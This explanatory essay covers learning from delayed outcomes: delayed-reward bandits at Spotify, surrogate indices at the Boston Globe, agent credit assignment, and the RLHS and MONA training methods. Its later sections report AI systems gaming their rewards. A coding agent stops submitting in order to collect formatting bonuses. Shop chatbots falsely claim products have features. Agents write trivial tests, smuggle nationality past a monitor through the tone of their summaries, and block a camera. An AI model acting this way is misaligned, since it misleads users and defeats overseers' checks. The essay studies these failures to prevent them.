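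For nine years, a random group of Facebook users saw no adverts in their news feeds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used payments for deactivating Facebook to estimate its value to 53,083 users, and found no significant difference between those with and without adverts. This measure is closer to benefit than a count of visits, because it includes what people would give up to keep the service. However, it still relies on users knowing what is good for them. For example, a pupil who depends on GPT Base for homework might demand a high price to stop using it, even if it harmed their learning.

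## Learning to act while the outcome is still pending

Even a company willing to run a nine-year experiment has to decide today what to show its users. Spotify, for example, adds new podcasts every day and wants to recommend the ones people will still be listening to two months later, but by the time it can identify them, they are no longer new.

### Bandits with delayed rewards

Researchers model this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, an algorithm chooses an option, called an arm, and sees only that arm's reward. It has to divide its choices between arms that have done well so far and arms it knows little about. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

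If a podcast recommender's rewards arrive 60 days late, it makes its first 60 days of choices without seeing any rewards. Adding users doesn't shorten the wait, because even ten million recommendations on the first day produce no 60-day results until day 60. Rewarding a quick proxy, such as whether a listener returns the next day, speeds up learning but may favour podcasts that do worse over 60 days.

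McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed a method for Spotify, described in *Impatient Bandits*, that uses each day of listening data as it arrives. In the 2023 paper, the reward is the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after discovering it, and a show's average reward is called its "stickiness". Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added a theorem and a live test in a longer paper of the same title.

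### A prior learned from past shows

A listener's record for one show is a trace of 59 zeros and ones, one for each day. McDonald and colleagues took the traces of 200 shows released between September and December 2021 and computed three things:

- $\mu$, the average trace over all the shows
- $\Sigma$, the covariance between days across shows, which captures whether shows with many returning listeners on day 5 also have many on day 40
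- $V$, the covariance between days across listeners to the same show

Before anyone has heard a new show, the model assumes that its average trace $\bar z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It also assumes that each listener's trace is $\bar z$ plus noise with covariance $V$. A normal distribution works well for averages over many listeners, although it describes individual zeros and ones poorly.

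The method depends on $\Sigma$ linking early days to late ones. In Spotify's data, the first eight days of a show's average trace explained half the variance in stickiness between shows, and the first month explained 95%.

### One update in numbers

We can split the 59 days into the first ten and the other 49 to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that listeners to past shows returned on an average of 1.5 of the first ten days and 2 of the later days, for an expected total of 3.5. Across shows, the variance is 0.25 for the early days and 1 for the later ones, and the covariance between them is 0.4. The total has a variance of $0.25 + 1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 2.05$, or a standard deviation of 1.43 days. These numbers are invented, but they give a spread close to that of the real shows, half of which had a stickiness between 2.6 and 4.6 days.

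Now $M$ people try a new show, and after ten days they have returned on 2.5 days on average, one more than expected. Individual listeners vary a lot, with a variance of 4, so their average has a noise variance of $4/M$. The covariance between a show's early days and its total is $0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65$. The updated mean and variance of the total are

$$3.5 + \frac{0.65}{0.25 + 4/M}\,(2.5 - 1.5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.05 - \frac{0.65^2}{0.25 + 4/M}.$$

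(McDonald and colleagues print a plus sign in the variance formula, but it has to be a minus, since data can only reduce this variance.)

| Listeners | Expected total days | Standard deviation | Chance of losing to an untried show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 50% |
| 16 | 4.8 | 1.10 | 24% |
| 400 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 6% |

With 16 listeners, the good start could easily be luck, so the estimate rises by only 1.3 days. With 400, it rises by 2.5 days. But even with unlimited listeners, the standard deviation would stay at 0.6 until data from later days arrived, because listening in the first ten days doesn't fully determine listening in the other 49.

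The right-hand column shows how the algorithm chooses. Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, draws one random value from the current belief about each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with 16 promising listeners gets 76% of the recommendations when the only alternative is an untried show. The algorithm draws again for each listener, which spreads a day's recommendations over all the shows that might be best. A rule without randomness could send everyone to the same show until new data arrived, which is a serious drawback when data arrive late.

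Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of this method (strictly, of a variant that assigns listeners in fixed proportions). Apart from a rounding error, it is the limit for an algorithm that waits for complete rewards, multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{uncertainty about a show's mean reward with early signals}}{\text{uncertainty without them}},$$

where uncertainty is measured in standard deviations, as if every earlier listener had received that show. In the example with 400 listeners, this factor is $0.65/1.43 \approx 0.45$. If the early signals are worthless it is 1, and the algorithm may as well wait.

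### The podcast experiments

McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations with 200 shows from early 2022 that they had not used to learn the prior. They compared four versions of Thompson sampling. The first used each day of listening data as it arrived, the second used rewards only once they were complete, and the third based its reward only on whether the listener returned on the second day. The fourth was given the complete record of future listening immediately, which is impossible in practice but shows the best attainable result.

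The version that waited for the outcome did badly for the first 60 days. The version that used the second-day proxy did as well as the full method for about a month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on a few mediocre shows. The full method did nearly as well as the version that was given the future outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a changing catalogue of 60 shows, with one new show replacing the oldest each day. Each show leaves at about the time its first complete results arrive, so an algorithm that waits for them gets them too late to act on. Over 340 days, that algorithm did no better than one using the second-day proxy, and the full method had less than half the regret of either.

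Most of the advantage comes from the prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one with no information about past shows, the method did about as badly as waiting for complete rewards.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts on a home-page shelf by the chance that a user would try a show, multiplied by the number of days they would then listen to it. The control version estimated listening days only from discoveries at least 60 days old, while the new version also used incomplete traces from more recent discoveries. For recently released shows, the new version led to nearly 30% more discoveries per recommendation seen and more than 50% more days of listening. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7% and discoveries fell slightly.

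This is strong evidence for the predictions, but it provides little evidence about Thompson sampling. Spotify left that out of the live version and ranked shows by their expected value instead. The live version could still learn about shows it ranked low, because people also discover podcasts elsewhere in the app. The control version was a weak baseline for new shows, since it gave every show without 60-day results the same default stickiness. The "long term" here is also only two months of listening.

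### Discounts at the Boston Globe

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* uses a surrogate index to address a similar problem. The Boston Globe wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. A discount may keep someone who would have cancelled, but it wastes money on someone who would have stayed anyway, and the difference in revenue emerges over years.

In August 2018, the researchers randomly chose 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, favouring those who seemed likely to cancel, and cut their price from \$6.93 to \$4.99 a week for eight weeks. They recorded six months of payments and counted the articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. A model fitted to earlier subscribers predicted long-run revenue from these data. The researchers then trained a policy that decided, from a subscriber's characteristics, whether to offer the discount.

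After 18 months they could compare policies using actual revenue.

| Policy trained on | Result in 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index, one month of signals | No detectable gain over offering no discounts |
| Surrogate index, two to six months of signals | Significant gain over offering no discounts |
| Short-term revenue, one to six months | No detectable gain over offering no discounts |
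| Surrogate index (six months) compared with true 18-month revenue | \$8 less per subscriber (95% interval: \$24 less to \$5 more) |

The discount lasted eight weeks, so one month of signals was too short to capture how people reacted to the price going back up.

The paper describes the policies trained on the index and on true revenue as statistically indistinguishable. Sigerson and colleagues, including Dean Eckles, one of the original researchers, later pointed out that this comparison had low statistical power. The original researchers tested the policies on a fifth of the data, which would contain only about 160 people who had received the discount. The two policies also agreed on 72% of subscribers, so only the other 28% provided information about the difference. The test would have needed more than three times as much data for an \$8 loss to reach twice its standard error. At the bad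 end of the interval, the index would have cost the newspaper about \$1.1 million across 45,000 subscribers. The result does rule out much larger losses, and the newspaper could act after six months instead of 18.

The second experiment, in July 2019, tested six treatments on about 95,000 subscribers and did not repeat this comparison. Five of the treatments were new, including a thank-you email and a \$20 gift card. The researchers used the 2018 policy to help choose whom to treat. They retrained it on many resampled copies of the data and treated each subscriber with a probability equal to the share of retrained policies that recommended treatment, a variant of Thompson sampling. The policy had not been trained on the new treatments, so the researchers assigned the six at random. A policy trained on the results gave about a quarter of subscribers nothing, a quarter just the email, and nearly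 everyone else one of the two smallest discounts.

The paper's main gain of \$4–5 million over three years is a projection from the surrogate index for both experiments, so it depends on the assumptions that the 18-month comparison was meant to test.

### When only some people can be treated

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* proves that the surrogate index leads to the best policy as long as it gets the sign of the effect right for every type of person, even if it gets the size wrong. If a discount gains \$50 from a subscriber and the index predicts \$10, the newspaper is still right to offer the discount.

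A surrogate that correctly shows who benefits from treatment is not enough when only some people can be treated, as Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*. Suppose $x$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 across people, and treatment improves the surrogate by $2 + x$ and the outcome by $2 - x$. Everyone benefits on both measures, so treating everyone is correct if there is no limit. If only half can be treated, a policy trained on the surrogate picks the people with $x$ above 0.5, whose outcomes improve by 1.25 on average. Treating the other half would have improved outcomes by 1.75 on average, and choosing at random by 1.5.

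The newspaper could email as many subscribers as it liked, but a recommender can fit only a few items on a screen. Surrogates can still work under such a limit. In advertising data from Criteo, Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on whether people saw an advert or visited the seller's site raised purchases much more than random assignment did.

### Passing credit back through a long task

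So far, each outcome has followed from a single decision, such as one recommendation or one discount. An agent working on a long task takes dozens of actions, which brings back the problem of credit assignment.

RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, turns this into a prediction problem. A neural network reads the record of a run step by step and predicts the final return after each step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction,

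$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1},$$

where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. Suppose a programming agent starts with a predicted chance of success of 0.3. Reading the documentation leaves it at 0.3, finding the faulty line raises it to 0.7, a clumsy edit lowers it to 0.6, and a correction that passes the tests raises it to 1. The four steps earn 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. As with potential-based shaping, lingering in a promising position earns nothing, and the agent gets credit for finding the fault immediately.

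RUDDER learned faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with long delays. But its network has to learn from complete runs, some of which must succeed. If every run fails, the network's prediction never changes, so no step receives any reward.

### Step rewards that caused a collapse

Developers of language-model agents often use simpler step rewards, such as a small bonus each time the agent formats a command correctly. Formatting is easy to check, but a correctly formatted command may do nothing to solve the problem.

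In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fix software bugs. It could run commands, edit files and search the web before submitting its changes. The outcome reward was 10 for a fix that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting no changes and −2 for never submitting. The agent also received 0.1 for each correctly formatted step and a further reward for how it used its tools.

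When Sun and colleagues simply added these rewards together, the agent almost stopped submitting its work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it submitted something in 47.6% of tasks before this training, 19.4% after 25 training steps and 1.4% after 100. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, and the reward totals show how this could happen. An agent that uses all 50 of its allowed steps without submitting earns 5 points for formatting and loses 2, for a total of 3. An agent that submits a failed fix after ten steps earns 1. An agent that almost never produces a working fix therefore earns more by issuing well-formatted commands until it runs out of steps.

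Their solution gives the step rewards only if the outcome reward is high enough. Similarly, a maths model can be given a bonus for brevity only when its answer is correct, so that it isn't rewarded for short wrong answers. With this condition, the agent submitted something in 93.8% of tasks after 75 training steps, though this fell to 80.6% after 100.

The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent did not get better at fixing software. It solved 0.2% of the problems before training and at every later check. After 75 steps, it had changed the code in only 22.4% of tasks, so most of its submissions were empty. The outcome reward encourages this because it deducts 1 point for an empty submission and 2 for no submission. It is also unclear how much the step rewards contributed. Sun and colleagues write that the gate closes if the changes are missing or empty, but their formula also closes it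 if a fix fails the tests. Under the formula, this agent would almost never have received a step reward, and the gate would have prevented the collapse by removing those rewards.

### Feedback at several timescales

In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) use signals from each step to adjust the credit from the final outcome instead of adding to it. They trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These environments respond to every action, and the response often shows whether the action worked.

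The short-term signal is +1 if the reply reports an effect, such as an object being picked up, −1 if the reply is "Nothing happens" or similar, and otherwise 0. The medium-term signal looks at the last few replies. It is −1 if all of them were negative, a smaller penalty if none was positive, and otherwise 0. A weighted sum of the two, $C_t$, then changes the step's ordinary return $R_t$, which comes from the discounted later rewards:

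$$\tilde R_t = \operatorname{clip}(1 + \lambda C_t,\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max})\, R_t.$$

The clip function keeps the multiplier between two limits. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both signals have a weight of 1, opening the right cupboard in a successful run gets 1.2 times the usual credit. A failed action gets 0.8 times the usual credit, and one that completes a series of failures gets 0.6 times.

Because the signals multiply the return, every step in a run that earns nothing gets zero reward, no matter how busy the agent was. If a return were negative, the method would penalize useful steps more than useless ones.

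With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method completed 96.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 83.3% for GRPO, which gives every step the same credit. Much of that gain is possible without the new signals. GraphGPO, which also assigns credit to individual steps, reached 95.3%, and its own runs varied by more than the difference between the two methods. GraphGPO also completed more WebShop purchases, 80.3% compared with 78.9%.

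These tasks are long only by the standards of language-model training. ALFWorld allowed 50 steps and WebShop 30, and an agent can repeat either task thousands of times. Huo and colleagues also had to list which replies count as good or bad. That is easy for a simulated kitchen but harder for tutoring, where a pupil might reply "I get it now" whether or not they understood.

### When an action is new in kind

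All these methods learn from cases whose outcomes are already known. Spotify had complete traces for older shows, the Boston Globe had years of revenue from earlier subscribers, and a programming agent can finish a task and run the tests. Past podcasts are a good guide to a new one because they are similar, but an action unlike anything in the records is harder to evaluate.

In *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) try to predict the long-run result of a policy that takes new actions, such as a school program that adds a chat with a language-model tutor. They ignore the actions and base the prediction on the situations people reach. They train a model on past pupils to predict the end-of-year result from a pupil's first three weeks of progress, then apply it to pupils with the new tutor. Past pupils count for more if their early progress resembles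 that of the new ones. The policy continues all year, whereas a surrogate index usually assumes that the treatment has ended before the signals are measured.

This method predicted long-run results better than earlier ones in simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging. Nam and colleagues also cite work on real batteries, in which predictions from early data cut the time needed to compare charging methods from 500 days to 16.

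The approach fails if the new policy leads to situations that past cases never reached, and it is less reliable if past cases rarely reached them. If half of the new pupils follow a path that only 1% of past pupils took, each of those past pupils counts 50 times, and a few unusual children determine the forecast. The owners can at least detect either problem by comparing the new pupils' records with the past ones.

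A model that predicts a long-term outcome from early signals may be wrong if those signals come to mean something different. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* gives the example of articles that only the most loyal subscribers normally read. If an offer persuades other people to read them, the model will wrongly classify those people as loyal subscribers. Similarly, a model trained on earlier students' practice grades would probably have overestimated how much the students with plain GPT-4 learned in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues.

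The podcast model can make the same mistake with high confidence. Suppose the new show in the worked example is a short series that people finish within ten days and never return to. After 400 listeners, the model predicts 6.0 days of listening, with a standard deviation of 0.65, but the true figure is 2.5. The model would correct its prediction as data showing days without listening came in, which a surrogate index fixed at ten days could not do. By then, Spotify would have been recommending the show too often for weeks.

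Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that a metric's early value predicts its long-run value poorly in some cases, including new products and radical changes. They also noted that decision-makers often know how a new experiment differs from past ones, for example from interviews with users, and they thought it right to adjust the long-run estimate by judgement.

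## Letting an evaluator judge the long-run consequences

If an action is so new that past outcomes are a poor guide, someone has to judge it before its consequences appear. The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, names two sources of this foresight. With foresight-via-optimization, the algorithm adds up the rewards of a whole run, so the system learns early steps that raise later rewards, whether or not anyone understands why they help. With foresight-via-reward, an evaluator (the person or model whose judgement serves as the reward) gives more reward to steps that look useful for the future.

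When the later rewards are sound, optimisation is more powerful than an evaluator's judgement because it can find plans that no person would have thought of. But the hypothetical tutor's training runs contain no reward for what a pupil can do a year later, so its owners have to rely on an evaluator. Two methods from 2025 differ in what information this evaluator should use. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees simulated consequences before giving a rating. In myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), the evaluator rates each step by how promising it seems, without using its actual consequences.

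### Why ratings on the spot reward raised expectations

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies AI systems that give advice. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A user who rates the advice at the end of the conversation has to predict what will happen, largely from what the AI has just told them. The AI can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by raising the user's expectations.

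Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can expect, given both. A rating on the spot reflects the foresight value,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],$$

where $b$ is the user's own belief about the world. The hindsight value replaces this belief with that of a world model, a predictor that has not seen the conversation:

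$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

The state of mind $z$ remains inside the brackets because the conversation affects what the user buys, though it no longer affects the estimate of what the purchase is worth.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, buying nothing 0, and buying an unsuitable one −1. If the shop's chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves with 0. If it falsely says one of its televisions is 8K, the customer buys it and expects a value of 1. An evaluator who rates the chatbot on the spot would give the lie 1 and the truth 0, but one who waits until the television arrives would give the lie −1 and the truth 0.

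OpenAI ran into this problem with the thumbs-up ratings behind its GPT-4o update, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the same weakness in human feedback generally.

### How hindsight simulation works

Making real people live with the consequences of bad advice before they rate it would be slow and sometimes unethical. RLHS simulates the consequences instead:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the AI and makes a decision.
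2. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the purchase meets the user's requirement.
3. The evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, sees the conversation and the result, and then gives feedback.
4. A standard algorithm trains the AI on this feedback.

The theory covers an evaluator who compares two runs after seeing $N$ steps of their consequences. It assumes that the evaluator prefers the better run with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference between the two returns. The unseen future can then change this difference by at most

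$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With a daily discount factor of 0.99 and no hindsight, the limit is 99 times the largest possible difference in one day's reward. With a year of hindsight it falls to 2.5 times, and with two years to 0.06 times. A long enough look at the consequences thus brings the evaluator's choices as close as one likes to those of someone who sees the whole future. The theorem limits the error from stopping the simulation early, but not the error from simulating the wrong future.

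### The consultancy chatbots

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. The customer sees three products and has one absolute requirement. Only the chatbot can see the products' features, and the listing leaves some of them unspecified. The large language model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots, and 10,000 of these comparisons were used as training data.

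True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays \$1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs \$1,438 has a true utility of 0.77. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating | True utility |
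|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot received nearly perfect ratings, yet at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, average utility was positive, even when the weaker model ran the simulation. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

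The effects also extended beyond the training task. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping and then tested it on TrustLLM, a general benchmark. Average accuracy on its hallucination tasks was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

A study with 200 people compared two versions of Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

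| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the results, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one served them much worse. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality and that information about results can correct them.

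The study is much weaker evidence about long-run consequences. It took about five minutes, the purchases were imaginary, and the "future" outcomes were mostly already listed in the product table, so nobody had to predict anything as uncertain as a pupil's progress over a year.

Hindsight also leaves out whatever the user never finds out. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualify, at \$950 and \$770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentions only the \$950 one. The customer buys it, finds that it has adjustable racks and has no reason to complain. In another version of the method, the evaluator sees the features and prices of all the products, which would expose the omission. For a tutor, the missing information is what the pupil would have learned from a different lesson. Real records never contain that, but a sufficiently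 accurate simulator could run both lessons.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different danger, in which a system uses an early step to prepare a later exploit. The paper calls this multi-step reward hacking. At least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward, and none is sufficient alone, so an evaluator who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

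In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ with the highest

$$r(s_i,a) + E\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

which is the expected return from that step onwards. MONA favours the action with the highest

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The objective no longer includes a sum over later rewards, so the optimisation is myopic and all the foresight comes from the evaluator.

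Suppose a programming agent writes tests and then code that must pass them. The evaluator scores the tests' quality, and this score counts a tenth as much toward the reward as the fraction of tests passed. Thorough tests score 0.9, but the agent's code passes only 70% of them. Easy tests score 0.8, and the code passes them all.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
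| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the total reward across both steps, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward, which is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The reward for the code trains only the code-writing step, so even an agent that knows how to exploit easy tests gains nothing in training by writing them.

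Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is trained on. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary training, but end with the current step under MONA. The evaluator's approval is still on the path, so the agent has an incentive to make each step look better than it is.

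MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply, and developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single replies already. In the experiments, the programming agent sometimes wrote code that listed each test's input and returned the expected output, though a penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect and less dangerous, provided developers choose steps small enough to evaluate.

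### The three test environments

The experiments compared ordinary training with MONA, using the same rewards for both. The agents in the programming and loan tasks were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google.

In the programming task, an AI judge scored the agent's tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on a separate set of good tests.

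The loan task used invented applications in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored well above this without alerting the monitor. It described applicants of one nationality more warmly than identical applicants of the other, then used the summary's tone to decide. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

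The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped. MONA training also removed the camera-blocking behavior from an agent that started out doing it every time.

MONA lowered the measured reward in the programming and loan tasks, but it improved the code, and the reward the loan agent lost came from using information it was supposed to ignore. These tasks favour MONA because the researchers designed them so that multi-step hacking would increase the measured reward.

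In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) raised a more specific doubt about the programming result. If a judge scores only correctness, ten copies of a correct trivial test deserve full marks, and MONA gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, replied that MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer them either. He also thought the AI judge slightly preferred more comprehensive tests, as a human judge would. MONA seems to need an evaluator with at least a slight preference for the better step, but the evaluator doesn't have to understand the hack.

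### What short-sighted training gives up

In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the evaluator would not have seen its value. They accept giving up plans that nobody understands, including good ones, in order to avoid the harmful ones.

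An agent that relies on an evaluator's foresight can still become more skilled than the evaluator. Suppose approval equals the return an expert could expect after taking over from the agent's next position. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this approval does at least as well as the expert. It always picks the action the expert would rate highest, which may be one the expert would not have thought of. Lindner says he often recognises a great research proposal that he could not have written.

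Filan thinks that even move 37 may be a weaker counterexample than it looks, because commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Some new openings that Go programs found make sense to people only after about ten more moves. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it can surpass its evaluator. The experiment would be useful because Go has an objective measure of skill and the arguments on both sides rest mostly on intuition.

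Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems with strongly superhuman abilities and for cases where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' hacks.

### One decision by the tutor

A single decision illustrates the difference between the methods. Suppose a pupil is stuck on fractions, and the tutor will set a quiz next week. The tutor can write out a worked solution, give a hint and let the pupil try, or drill one type of question and then fill the quiz with that type. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

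| Choice | Pupil's rating now | Quiz next week | Teacher's approval | Skill after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hint | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Drill, then an easy quiz | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The pupil's rating alone favours the worked solution. Ordinary training on the rating plus the quiz favours the drill, which scores 17, compared with 12 for either alternative. The drill is a multi-step hack, since it scores highest only because the tutor also sets the quiz.

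The result of hindsight simulation depends on how far ahead it runs. An evaluator who sees the pupil's ability after a year prefers the hint, but one who sees only the quiz score prefers the drill, because the simulation has reproduced the reward hack and the high score it earns.

Under MONA, a teacher gives the tutor's proposal an approval score without seeing any results. The rating plus this score comes to 12 for the worked solution, 14 for the hint and 12 for the drill, so the hint ranks highest. The teacher only has to find the narrow drill less useful than the hint, and can do so without knowing that the tutor could rig the quiz. But if the tutor used a polished explanation to persuade the teacher to score the worked solution 6 instead of 3, its total would rise to 15 and exceed the hint's 14.

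### Whether the evaluator should see the consequences

Hindsight simulation shows the evaluator the consequences of an action, but Farquhar and colleagues found that doing this can undo MONA's protection. In a variant of the loan task, they let a frozen model finish each run and used the resulting score as the approval for the agent's summary. Reward hacking returned, even though the agent's training was still short-sighted. The agent learned to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but whose tone led the frozen model to use it.

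They arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The evaluator considers whether the step would help the evaluator to finish the task.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast.
4. The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
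5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer to have the evaluator predict how useful the step will be. They directly criticise hindsight simulation, one of the simulated options, because they think it addresses sycophancy, a one-step hack, in a way that can bring back multi-step hacks. They would rather keep the evaluator's predictions and address one-step hacks through scalable oversight, which uses tools such as AI critics to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

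Their objection matters less for the shopping chatbot, which gives advice in one short conversation and has little chance to prepare anything. The main danger there is raised expectations, which hindsight deals with directly. An agent that works for weeks and can influence its later evaluations is closer to the loan task. The tutor has both problems, because it talks to pupils who rate it and also sets their quizzes.

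As a partial compromise, Shah recommends in the discussion under the blog post that the evaluator of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that a click opens. This prevents many silly mistakes without revealing anything about later rewards.

### Wrong and exploitable simulators

A simulator's small errors can add up. If a simulated pupil has a 99% chance of reacting as the real one would in each of 100 sessions, the chance that it does so in all of them is only 37%. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a paper on recommender agents, warns that such errors can produce misleading conclusions about long-term welfare, and that agents may learn a simulator's quirks and then do badly with real people.

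*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played pupils with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their behaviour hardly more than feedback aimed at a different one. The models dropped the misconception and solved the problem again, even when told to consider whether the feedback was relevant. A tutor trained on such simulated pupils would get about as much reward for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. Using a stronger model may not help, since better problem-solving made the simulations less faithful.

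Liang and colleagues answer the worry about inaccurate simulators by noting that the world model does not receive the conversation as input. Its mistakes therefore do not depend on what the chatbot said, and the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions. They also expect the method to improve as world models do, even if those models are not aligned.

This addresses the worry about persuasion but not the one about selection. Suppose the world model wrongly treats a certain brand of television as having 8K resolution. The chatbot can't cause that error, but it still gets a higher reward for recommending the brand, and training will reinforce those recommendations. The better result with the larger world model (0.18 against 0.12) is at least consistent with the world model's accuracy mattering.

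Researchers can correct a simulator by comparing it with reality. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that simulates a user's conversation on several models and compares the results with the real conversation. AI judges note what each simulation got wrong, and another model uses these notes to improve its description of the user. The tutor's owners could do this for single lessons. To do it for the pupil's ability a year later, they would need results from a year later, and they are using a simulator because they don't have those results.

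### Evaluators who can be swayed

An evaluator who predicts a plan's consequences can also be misled by foreseeing its good results but not how they come about. Filan put this objection to Lindner, drawing on a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual company structure. The evaluator correctly predicts large profits and approves, without noticing that the profits will come from something shady. The AI is rewarded immediately for preparing a later hack, so short-sighted training does not prevent the hack.

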